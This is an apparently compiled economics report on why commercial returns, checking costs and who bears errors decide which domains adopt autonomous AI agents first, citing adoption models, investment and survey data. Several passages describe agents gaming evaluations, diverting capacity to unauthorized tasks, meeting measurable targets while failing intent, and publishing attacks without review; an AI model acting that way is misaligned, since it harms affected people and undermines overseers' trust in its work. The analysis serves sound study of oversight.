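# How commercial returns decide which domains get autonomous AI first

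## The question and the terms it needs

Companies hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) in some lines of business years before they do in others. The obvious explanation is that firms automate first where they expect the most profit. The first question is how much of the actual order this explains. The second is whether, in domains where profit is high and few people can notice mistakes, autonomous systems arrive before the safeguards they need.

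Software is furthest along. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes 90% of the company's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Both companies build AI and are not typical, and the share of code AI writes across the industry has not been measured. Engineers still approve the code at Google, and at Anthropic their job is now to direct and review what Claude produces, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

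Medical AI systems that act alone are still rare. Utah became the first US state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and its medical board wants the pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). State and federal laws do not ordinarily allow such renewals, but Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, 2026, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*). In October the state also authorized an AI system to issue first-time acne prescriptions, but doctors must review every case (WBAP, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four pilots in the state: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

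The evidence for law is less direct. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) names the fields outside software where customers had begun to use its models as agents, and law is not among them. Yet lawyers' and doctors' time is expensive, so if wages alone decided the order, both professions would be among the first to get autonomous agents. Anthropic suggests that trust could grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance because verifying an agent's work there may take a lot of effort, whereas an engineer can run a program and see whether it works. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) generalize the point in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which presents one of several formal models of adoption. They argue that the first AI products to spread widely were those whose output a person could verify in seconds.

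### Agents, autonomy and oversight

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Economists often include independence in their definition. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), for example, considers systems that plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight.

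In this report, an *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running code, sending messages, moving money or steering a machine. The definition doesn't require any particular degree of independence, because this report compares how much independence firms grant in different domains and tries to explain the differences.

*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. It is a property of a deployment, meaning a system in a particular job under particular rules, and not of the model alone. Lassiter and Bent use the word differently, for an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance. The two need separating because users can give the same product very different degrees of autonomy. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user to approve every action by default. Anthropic found that people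 with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure passed 40%.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil, grade each system on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. At the first level of the permission scale, agents act only when a person calls on them. At the third, they carry out multi-step work under supervision, and at the fifth, they operate within policies that people set beforehand, with nobody following the steps.

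One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could work at the fourth level of autonomy, but the company holds it at the third because an ungoverned repair job can corrupt data that other systems rely on. A second system helps engineers review roughly 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at the third level, but the company allows it only to advise. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a badly sized piece of equipment cannot be removed from the well without consequences. In both cases, the company based the level of autonomy on the consequences of an error and how easy it would be to catch.

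*Adoption* means firms using a technology in real work, rather than testing it or investing in it. *Oversight* means that people or institutions, inside the firm or outside it (such as a regulator), can see what a system does and stop or correct it. Oversight does not require approving every step. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps than newcomers but interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

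*Safeguards* are the tests, permission limits, monitoring, incident reporting, standards and insurance that reduce harm from AI systems or compensate for it. Anthropic estimated that 80% of the individual actions it sampled came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Claude classified the actions and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true share under direct human oversight is probably lower.

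### Who pays for an error

A wrong insurance decision may lead to a complaint against the insurer and leave the customer without an operation. *Private harm* is the part of the damage that falls on the firm deploying the agent. *Social harm* is the total damage to everyone, including the firm. An *externality* is the part that falls on people who had no say in the decision to use the agent.

The law determines much of the private share of harm, meaning the part that firms themselves bear. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes rules for dividing liability, and one of its test cases is an agent that turns criticism into a personal attack on someone's reputation and publishes it without human review. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had deliberately given the agent and on any warnings they had disregarded. The company that built or deployed the system could still bear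 the main liability if it allowed such publication without requiring review. Such rules would raise private harm where firms grant the most autonomy.

Some damage is spread too widely for anyone to sue over it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert resources to tasks their owners never authorized, and each diversion slightly raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone. Each firm takes that risk as given when it decides how much AI capacity to buy, so investment that looks attractive to each firm can be excessive for all of them together.

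### Three ways to be first

Which domain came first depends on the measure. One measure is money, above all venture capital, which is funding given to young private companies in exchange for ownership, in the hope of a large later gain. Another is use, meaning how many firms rely on agents and for how much of their work. A third is how much firms let agents act without direction.

These measures can rank the same domains differently. Investors fund a product before anyone uses it, and a robot maker can raise money for years before any of its machines does paid work, so a domain may rank high on investment but low on use.

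Heavy use of agents also doesn't always mean high autonomy. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls (single actions by an agent), and software accounted for almost half of them, far more than any other domain. Anthropic then had Claude score the actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated cryptocurrency trading, a small part of finance, averaged 7.7, and sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6. Putting bug fixes into live web applications, an important part of software, averaged 4.8, and fetching patients' medical records averaged 3.2.

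The scores are useful only for comparing kinds of action, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Counting tool calls also overstates software's share, because one software job can involve many small edits. The figures for code at Google and Anthropic are limited too, because they measure use but not how closely engineers looked at the code.

### The firm's decision

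A firm that uses an agent for a task gains the labour it saves plus any extra output, including work that nobody would have done at the old price. Anthropic reported, for instance, that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to the company's systems, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

The cost of running the agent reduces these gains, as does the *checking cost*, which is what a person or firm spends to establish that the AI's work is right. The checking cost is substantial even in software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and found that coding agents raised productivity but that code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

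The *approval cost* is the price of getting permission to use the agent at all, from a regulator, an insurer or the firm's own lawyers, spread over the tasks it will do. Utah lowered this cost for prescription renewals when it waived its rules. Last comes the expected cost of errors. For one task:

*G = L + V − R − C − A − p × h*

Here *G* is the firm's gain, *L* the labour saved, *V* the value of extra output, *R* the running cost, *C* the checking cost and *A* the approval cost. *p* is the chance that an error gets through, and *h* is the private harm from one error. The gain to society has the same terms except that *H*, the social harm from one error, replaces *h*. When *H* is larger than *h*, a deployment can be profitable for the firm but a net loss to society.

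Two invented examples show how this happens. Both leave out extra output and approval cost, count only errors a person would not have made, and assume that the staff find other work of equal value.

In the first example, a shop decides refund requests. A person costs $5 per request and an agent costs $0.50. The agent makes a mistake on 2% of requests, and the shop pays the full $40 to fix each one. The shop therefore gains 5 − 0.50 − 0.02 × 40, or $3.70, per request by using the agent. Society gains the same amount because nobody else bears any cost.

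In the second, an insurer decides claims. A person costs $30 per claim and an agent $1. The agent errs in 5% of cases, and each wrong decision does $2,000 of damage, most of it to the customer. The insurer pays 5% of that, or $100. Without any checking, the insurer's gain per claim from using the agent is 30 − 1 − 0.05 × 100, or $24, while society's is 30 − 1 − 0.05 × 2,000, a loss of $71. If the insurer paid $15 per claim for a check that finds and fixes every error, its gain and society's would both be 30 − 1 − 15, or $14.

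| Task | Firm's gain per task | Society's gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, no check | $3.70 | $3.70 |
| Insurance claims, no check | $24 | −$71 |
| Insurance claims, $15 check | $14 | $14 |

The insurer makes $10 more per claim by skipping the $15 check, which would save it only $5 in expected losses. It would replace the person either way, so the profit motive leads it to adopt the agent but not the safeguard. The check would be worth buying if it cost less than $5. Alternatively, the law could make the insurer bear more of the expected damage, which is $100 per claim. A $15 check would then be worth buying once the insurer's share exceeded 15%.

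Real firms can also review some decisions and not others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple conceptual formula for how much to review, which allows for errors that spread from one unreviewed action to the next. When the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, reviewing everything is cheapest. In the paper's example, where the harm is a third of the review cost, the firm reviews about a fifth of actions. The claims task fits the second case for the insurer, whose expected harm is $5 against a $15 review, and the first case for society, whose expected harm is $100.

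It is generous to assume that the $15 check catches every error. If it caught 90% of them, society's gain per claim would fall from $14 to $4, and at 80% it would become a loss of $6. The insurer would hardly notice, because it would still gain $13. Estimates of how much autonomy is safe are sensitive to the share of errors that review catches. *READY or Not* (2026) tested rules for deciding which of an agent's cases go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the 496 rules then sent every case to a person.

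Better checks also tend to cost more. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), checking starts with obvious errors, which are cheap to find, and moves on to independent recomputation and expert consultation. The model also includes the cost of redoing the work when a check finds a mistake. For the insurer, that would add 5% of $30, or $1.50 a claim.

### Five questions for every domain

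A ranking by profit alone would miss some differences between the refund task and the claims task. Asking the same five questions about each domain, from software engineering to humanoid robots, reveals such differences.

1. What is the return? This covers the labour saved and the extra output, less the cost of running the system.
2. Who invested, and when? The dates show whether money arrived ahead of use or followed it.
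3. What does it cost to check the AI's work? The quality of the check matters here as well as its price.
4. Who bears the harm from errors? The answer gives the distance between *h* and *H*.
5. Did safeguards come before or after autonomous use? The formula cannot answer this one. It takes two dates: when firms first let a system act without approval of each step, and when the tests, limits, reporting rules or insurance for that use took effect.

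## Economic models of which sectors adopt first

Economists studied the order in which people adopt new technologies long before AI. Their classic case is hybrid corn, seed produced by crossing inbred lines, which US farmers began to plant widely in the 1930s. Some regions switched more than ten years before others. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted an S-shaped growth curve to adoption data for each state and for smaller crop-reporting districts, estimating when adoption started, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. Differences in profit explained much of the variation in all three.

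Seed companies' profits largely determined when hybrid corn reached each district. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and they began where they could sell the most seed. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, dated each district's start to the year when hybrids covered 10% of its corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Districts with denser corn planting generally started earlier (rank correlation 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast). The Southeast lagged partly because its public research stations produced few useful hybrids before the mid-1940s and partly because private seed companies faced obstacles there.

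After that, the speed of adoption depended on farmers' own profits. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more almost everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest on good land. A 15% gain is 9 bushels an acre on land that yields 60, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Farmers in and around Iowa switched fastest. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, adoption levelled off at 30 to 60% because the seed was not profitable on the worst land.

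Profit may not explain why farmers first adopted hybrid corn. According to *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936, and a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture better explains the earliest adoption. Wallace, who ran the department, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had money in it. The 1936 drought then showed that hybrids withstood dry weather better. Sutch argues in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn-Belt Drought* that this persuaded some farmers to buy seed that was unattractive in normal years, and that the sales paid for research into new varieties. If so, early adoption helped make hybrids profitable.

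A farmer who planted bad hybrid corn seed lost his own harvest, so private harm and social harm were nearly the same. With AI the two can differ, and newer models cover how that affects the order of adoption.

### Damage that the adopter does not pay for

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology of quality *Qₒ* or a new one of quality *Qₙ*. A sector's yearly output is *Qₒ* with the old technology and *αQₙ* with the new one, where *α* measures how well the new technology suits that sector. The old technology improves at a yearly rate of *gₒ* and the new one at a faster rate, *gₙ*.

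The new technology may also turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event that Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. *μ* is the probability that a disaster will ever come, given that none has come yet. If one is coming, it arrives at rate *λ* a year. After it arrives, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage of *δQₙ* a year. The damage is proportional to *Qₙ* because a more capable technology can do more harm when misused.

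If a sector is using the new technology when the disaster strikes, there is a probability *η* that it cannot stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

Time brings information. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and *μ* falls at the rate *λμ(1 − μ)*. If *μ* is 20% and *λ* is 0.05, *μ* falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year. Society should therefore adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. It should use the new technology in a sector when:

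*αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) − (α − δ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]*

The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The square brackets contain the loss from being trapped, which is the value of all future output from the old technology minus the value of the new technology's future output net of damage. *ρ* is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value output the later it comes. Dividing a yearly amount by *ρ* minus its growth rate gives the present value of the whole stream. Acemoglu and Lensman concentrate on cases where damage exceeds output, so *α − δ* is negative and adds to the loss.

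Firms apply the same rule, except that they count only their private harm, *γ*, instead of the social harm, *δ*. These correspond to *h* and *H* in the formula for a single task.

### A worked example

In this example, the discount rate is 0.05, and the growth rate is 0.03 for the new technology and 0.01 for the old. Quality is 1.5 for the new technology and 1 for the old. *α* is 1 in both sectors, and *μλη* is 0.01, a 1% chance each year of being trapped. In sector A, the social harm is 2 and the private harm is 1.1. In sector B, the social harm is 1.5 and the private harm is 1.4.

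Switching to the new technology raises either sector's output this year by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The old technology's future output is worth 1/0.04 = 25. For society, being trapped with the new technology in sector A would add a loss of (2 − 1) × 1.5/0.02 = 75, for a total loss of 100. A 1% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 1. A firm in sector A counts only (1.1 − 1) × 1.5/0.02 = 7.5 on top of the 25, so its expected loss is 0.325, which is less than the 0.5 it gains.

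| Sector and viewpoint | Harm counted | Cost of being trapped | Expected loss this year | Gain this year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, society | 2 | 100 | 1.000 | 0.5 | Wait |
| A, firm | 1.1 | 32.5 | 0.325 | 0.5 | Adopt |
| B, society | 1.5 | 62.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | Wait |
| B, firm | 1.4 | 55 | 0.550 | 0.5 | Wait |

Firms adopt in A now and wait in B. Society would wait in both, and would eventually adopt in B first. The length of each delay depends on how fast *μ* falls. With *λ* at 0.05 and *η* at 0.5, the values Acemoglu and Lensman use in their illustration, *μ* starts at 40%. If no disaster occurs, firms adopt in B after a little over a year, while society would adopt in B after about three years and in A after about ten.

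The new technology is equally productive in the two sectors, so only private harm determines which firms adopt first. A difference in productivity could also change the order. With these numbers, a rise of 0.1 in *α* offsets a rise of 0.3 in private harm. Firms in B would adopt immediately if *α* there were 1.03 instead of 1, but immediate adoption in A would be worthwhile for society only if *α* there were above 1.22. A sector can therefore adopt early because the return is high or because others would bear the harm, and the reason cannot be inferred from the adoption date.

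Faster progress can be a reason for society to wait. In the illustration by Acemoglu and Lensman, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. More capable technology does more damage after a disaster, and rapid growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so society loses relatively little by a short delay. The result holds only for large damage, and where the damage is smaller than the output, faster progress is a reason to adopt faster.

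### Taxes and bans

A tax on using the new technology can make firms act as society would. The right tax is the expected harm that the firm ignores:

*tax = μλη × (δ − γ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)*

In the example, the tax is 0.675 a year in sector A and 0.075 in sector B. Adding 0.675 to the firm's expected loss of 0.325 gives society's expected loss of 1, so firms in A wait. As *μ* falls and quality rises, the government must keep adjusting both taxes.

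A single tax rate for every sector would not work here, because it delays everyone but firms with the lowest private harm still move first. A uniform tax high enough to keep firms out of A for ten years would keep them out of B even longer, although it would be best for society if B adopted after three years. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a uniform tax can achieve the best outcome only if sectors with more social harm also have more private harm.

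A temporary ban on the most dangerous sectors can correct the order of adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors below some level of social harm may adopt freely and the others must wait until a set date. If the technology were banned in A for ten years, firms in B would adopt after about one year. That would still be roughly two years early, but A would no longer come first.

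Both policies require regulators to know roughly how much harm each sector could do, and a tax also requires them to know how much of that harm firms would pay for. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume regulators know something about social harm, and they cite the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. They also assume that private harm is at least as large as the output from the new technology, so firms abandon it after a disaster if they can. A firm that pays for only a small part of the damage, like the insurer in the earlier example, might keep using the technology, and a tax that applied only before the disaster would then be too weak.

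### Learning about harm by adopting

The case for waiting depends on how people learn about harms. In the model, the disaster arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses the new technology or all of them do, so society can learn while it waits. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only through real use.

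As a hypothetical example, suppose full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that the technology is harmful and also causes damage of 3 in each period. The expected result per period is 1 − 0.35 × 3, or −0.05, so a government that expected to learn nothing more about the risk would never allow the technology.

Now suppose that full adoption in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, the government withdraws it. If it is not, which has a probability of 65%, society gains 1 in the second period. The expected total is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 1, or 0.535, so adopting at once is worthwhile.

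If the government cannot withdraw the technology, adopting it everywhere produces an expected loss of 0.095. The best plan is to adopt it in about 46% of the economy, look for harm, and expand if none appears. Irreversibility therefore supports caution, as Acemoglu and Lensman argue, but some early use can still be worth the risk. They list this kind of experimentation as a subject for future work.

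Tests before release work well for medicines and buildings, as Gans notes. They work less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology, as students might when they can use AI for their assignments.

The argument for early adoption also depends on someone noticing the harm. Gans assumes that the chance of a warning equals the share of the economy that has adopted. If an insurer's customers never find out why it refused their claims, even wide use will produce few warnings. Society learns least from adoption in the domains with the least oversight, where firms also have the weakest reason to wait.

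Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits* and propose a cap on how far a firm may expand its use of the technology in each period. Unlike a sandbox, which ends on a date fixed in advance, the cap can be tightened or loosened by the regulator as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or how far its interests differ from society's.

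### The cost of checking

None of these models includes the cost of checking the AI's work, which is central to the theory of Catalini and colleagues. They compare two costs for each task:

*cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)*

*cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience*

A task's complexity is roughly the number of things someone would have to measure to do it well. Available knowledge includes public information and a firm's private data. Computing power and knowledge are growing quickly, so the cost of automating tasks keeps falling.

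The cost of verifying work depends on how quickly errors appear and who checks for them. A compiler can reject faulty code in milliseconds, whereas a bad venture capital investment can take years to become apparent. Experienced checkers spot problems sooner but also earn more. If doubling an expert's experience halves the checking time but triples the expert's wage, checking costs 50% more.

A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the human wage. It can afford to check the task when the check costs less than its budget for verification. Catalini and colleagues use these two tests to divide work into four zones:

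| | Firm can afford the check | Firm cannot afford the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As AI gets cheaper, agents can do more tasks for less than a person would cost. The tasks that firms can afford to check enter the safe industrial zone. The others enter the runaway risk zone, where it costs too much to check whether the agent did the work properly.

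Firms may still deploy agents in the runaway risk zone for the same reason the insurer in the earlier example skipped its check, and because some of the damage stays hidden. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality, in which agents meet measurable targets but fail to do what people wanted. A change in liability rules can move a task from this zone to the safe one, because a firm that pays for more of the harm will spend more on checking.

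Automation could raise the cost of checking agents' work later. Experts learn by doing routine work early in their careers, and agents are taking over much of that work. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Firms that hire fewer beginners now may have fewer people able to do the checking in ten years.

### Does checking have to take human time?

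Software's early lead fits this theory. The theory's gloomier forecast is that the gap between what agents can do and what people can check will keep widening. That forecast assumes that human time limits how much checking gets done.

Part of that claim is true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can run, such as an automatic test of a program, as execution, and use "verification" only for the checks people still have to do. The practical question for each domain is what share of its checks machines can take over.

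In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question. At such prices, having AI check every task would be nearly free.

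The estimate covers benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, where the correct answer or the winner is easy to establish. It is therefore very useful for judging the cost to automate but of little use for judging the cost to verify. For the insurer in the earlier example, a 13-fold fall would cut the running cost from $1 to about 8 cents a claim, but the human check would still cost $15.

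Buyers have also seen only part of this fall. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compared posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%, compared with about 92% for a 13-fold fall. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use far more text per task. Roodman and Bye instead measure the cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what buyers pay.

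Even free AI checks help only if the checker catches errors the agent missed. Catalini and colleagues warn that systems with similar training share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 5 errors in every 100 cases. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves 0.5 per 100. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60% of the errors, 3 remain, and the firm may believe it has solved the problem.

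People can find out which is true by reviewing a sample. Having experts review 500 cases at $15 each costs $7,500, which is 75 cents a case when spread over 10,000 cases and less than a cent over a million. Human time then limits how many different systems a firm can check more than how many tasks each system can do.

Sampling shows how often an agent fails, but it does not catch every failure. It suits refunds, where the average error matters, much better than surgery, where a single error can kill. It also requires a correct answer to compare with, which ExxonMobil's engineers lacked for the system that reviews field reports. The assumption that human time limits checking therefore holds best where errors are severe, slow to appear or hard to recognise. It is weaker in software, because machines can run many of the tests, although human review still slowed the firms that Chen and Stratton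 studied.

### Prices as a brake

Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards unchecked deployment, but Pinter, of the Bank for International Settlements, finds a market force that works the other way. Each agent in his model values both the firm's profit and its own score on an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The owner cannot directly control how the agent divides its computing capacity between that task and useful work.

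If agents neglect useful work, firms have less reason to hire people to work alongside them, and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Agents put some value on profit, so they then have more reason to return to useful work. Pinter calls this price discipline. It weakens when diverted capacity raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, because the loss would reduce firms' profits but not the agents' scores.

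The model implies that firms invest too much in AI when there is one sector, but adding a second can reverse this result. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices that need it. Extra AI capacity in devices increases the supply of devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work in software then pays better, so the software agent does more of it. Device makers do not take this benefit into account, so they may invest too little.

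In Pinter's numerical example, the agent in one sector diverts about 61% of its capacity and the agent in the other about 0.25%. Expanding the second sector slightly reduces total diversion and raises welfare. A small charge on AI capacity in the high-diversion sector raises welfare, but the same charge in the other sector lowers it. An equal charge on both raises welfare by less than a charge on the high-diversion sector alone.

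These results come from a simplified model of the economy. Pinter tested 27 combinations of values for how strongly agents care about their scores, and expanding the low-diversion sector raised welfare in 25. The effect disappears when buyers can easily substitute one product for the other, and it requires agents to care at least somewhat about profit. Four leading AI models, asked for plausible values for the one-sector version, gave estimates that imply little diversion for now, but these are judgements rather than measurements.

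Pinter also lets firms pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to the agent. If every firm verifies more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. Extra spending on verification therefore does not always raise welfare, but moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does, because agents divert less and the risk of a common loss falls without reducing useful output.

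## What investment figures, surveys and usage records show

Domains rank differently in investment figures, surveys and usage records. Venture capitalists favoured driverless vehicles for a decade, then companies that build AI models. In surveys of firms, information businesses (mainly software and publishing), professional services and finance rank highest. Agents do far more of their recorded work in software than anywhere else, but users give them the most freedom in niches such as cryptocurrency trading.

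### Where investors put their money

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* has the longest record of investment by industry, covering nearly 85,000 deals with more than 33,000 AI companies since 2012. Companies working on mobility and autonomous vehicles raised $147.4 billion from 2012 to 2022, more than any other industry, and 94% of it went to companies in the US and China. Health care and biotechnology had a shorter boom during the pandemic, when annual investment rose from about $8 billion in 2019 to $25 billion in 2021. It was about $20 billion in 2025.

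IT infrastructure and hosting has received more AI venture funding than any other category since about 2023. In 2025 it took $109.3 billion, or 42% of the $258.7 billion that venture investors put into AI. The category includes model developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. A developer's customers can use the same model to write code, answer complaints or summarise medical notes, so its funding does not show which of these domains investors expected to pay off first.

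A few very large deals dominate the totals. Deals over $100 million made up 73% of the money invested in 2025, and the five largest came to nearly $63 billion, while the median deal was $5 million. Even if all five went to IT infrastructure, that category would still have received about $46 billion from other deals, more than twice as much as health care. The order of the smaller categories is less certain, since a single billion-dollar deal could change it.

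Venture data also leave out what established companies spend on their own AI. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment in the European Union could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that AI companies raised worldwide that year.

For a breakdown by product, Wright, Javaheri and colleagues (2025), in *2026 Artificial Intelligence Outlook*, asked each analyst at the data company PitchBook to name the AI subsector they would invest in. They then compared the money each subsector had raised with the size its market might reach. This is a selection from their list:

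| Subsector | US capital invested, 2022 to October 2025 ($ billion) | Estimated market in 2030 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models (general-purpose AI models) | 115.9 | 136.2 |
| Self-driving software | 23.5 | 42.0 |
| Data management software | 16.8 | 155.6 |
| Payment systems for AI agents | 13.1 | 76.5 |
| Customer service | 6.7 | 56.2 |
| Drug discovery tools | 2.1 | 60.0 |
| Radiology | 1.3 | 20.0 |
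| World models for games | 1.2 | 267.0 |

Subsectors with larger markets tend to have more capital invested in them. The rank correlation is 0.62 across the 14 subsectors with figures for both, and 0.86 without world models. World models generate interactive game worlds, and their estimated market is so large because the games industry is already large.

This is only weak evidence that expected profit directs investment. The analysts already knew where the money had gone when they estimated the markets' sizes, and market size measures sales rather than profit. The list also omits code generation, the best-known use of AI agents. PitchBook's analyst for that field considered it overheated and chose data management instead.

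More recent figures are less detailed. AI companies received a record 61% of venture dollars in the first quarter of 2026, according to *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026), by the law firm Fenwick. Fenwick found some of the largest median funding rounds in hardware, cryptocurrency, gaming and AI, and more moderate ones in health care and biotechnology. Those medians indicate roughly how enthusiastic investors are about an industry, but they do not isolate the companies that sell agents.

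### Which firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, Kent Applied's compilation of the results, puts the share that had used AI at 25.0% in the period to November 1, 2026. Census figures that Poets&Quants for Undergrads reported earlier in the year were much higher for some office-based sectors, led by information at 43.7%, followed by professional, scientific and technical services at 37.6% and finance and insurance at 36.0%.

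Health care was close to the average, at 25.3%. Nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

A change to the Census Bureau's survey question makes the trend in AI use hard to follow. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes in October 2025. It then broadened the question to cover any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), and the next result was 17.3%.

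In October 2026, the Bureau changed the wording again under an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The reported rate in health care fell from 27.6% in the last survey with the old wording to 24.6% in the first with the new wording, while the rate for all firms barely changed. It is unclear from the survey alone whether clinics used less AI or the new term confused them.

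Health care ranks lower in payment records than in the Census survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents an index from Ramp, a company that processes business spending. Information had the highest share of firms paying for AI, followed closely by finance, then by manufacturing, retail and health care. The index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, which could explain health care's lower rank if many clinics get AI through the software they already use for records and billing.

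The overall rates differ even more. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid for AI in September, that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations used it regularly, and that the Census rate is about a quarter. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, whereas the Census Bureau also covers firms with a handful of employees. Willison calculated that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

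Company filings also show technology firms in the lead. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to grade the annual reports of large US companies on a five-point scale of AI adoption. In 2025, 62% of technology firms used AI in production or had built it deeply into their business, compared with 21% of all the firms. The gap is partly because technology firms sell AI. Meta gets the top score partly because AI runs through its own products, so the score is weak evidence of whether its accountants use agents.

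*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses extra survey questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60% used AI. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it to assist people with tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs. A law firm whose lawyers ask a chatbot to summarise a contract counts as an adopter, just like a software company whose agents change live code.

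### Which firms use agents

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. The survey asked specifically about agents, defined as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

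IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* summarises a survey in which 12% of respondents across all industries reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Among technology companies, 31% were scaling agents in software engineering. Consumer goods and retail companies used them most in marketing and sales, and advanced manufacturers used them in supply chains and production.

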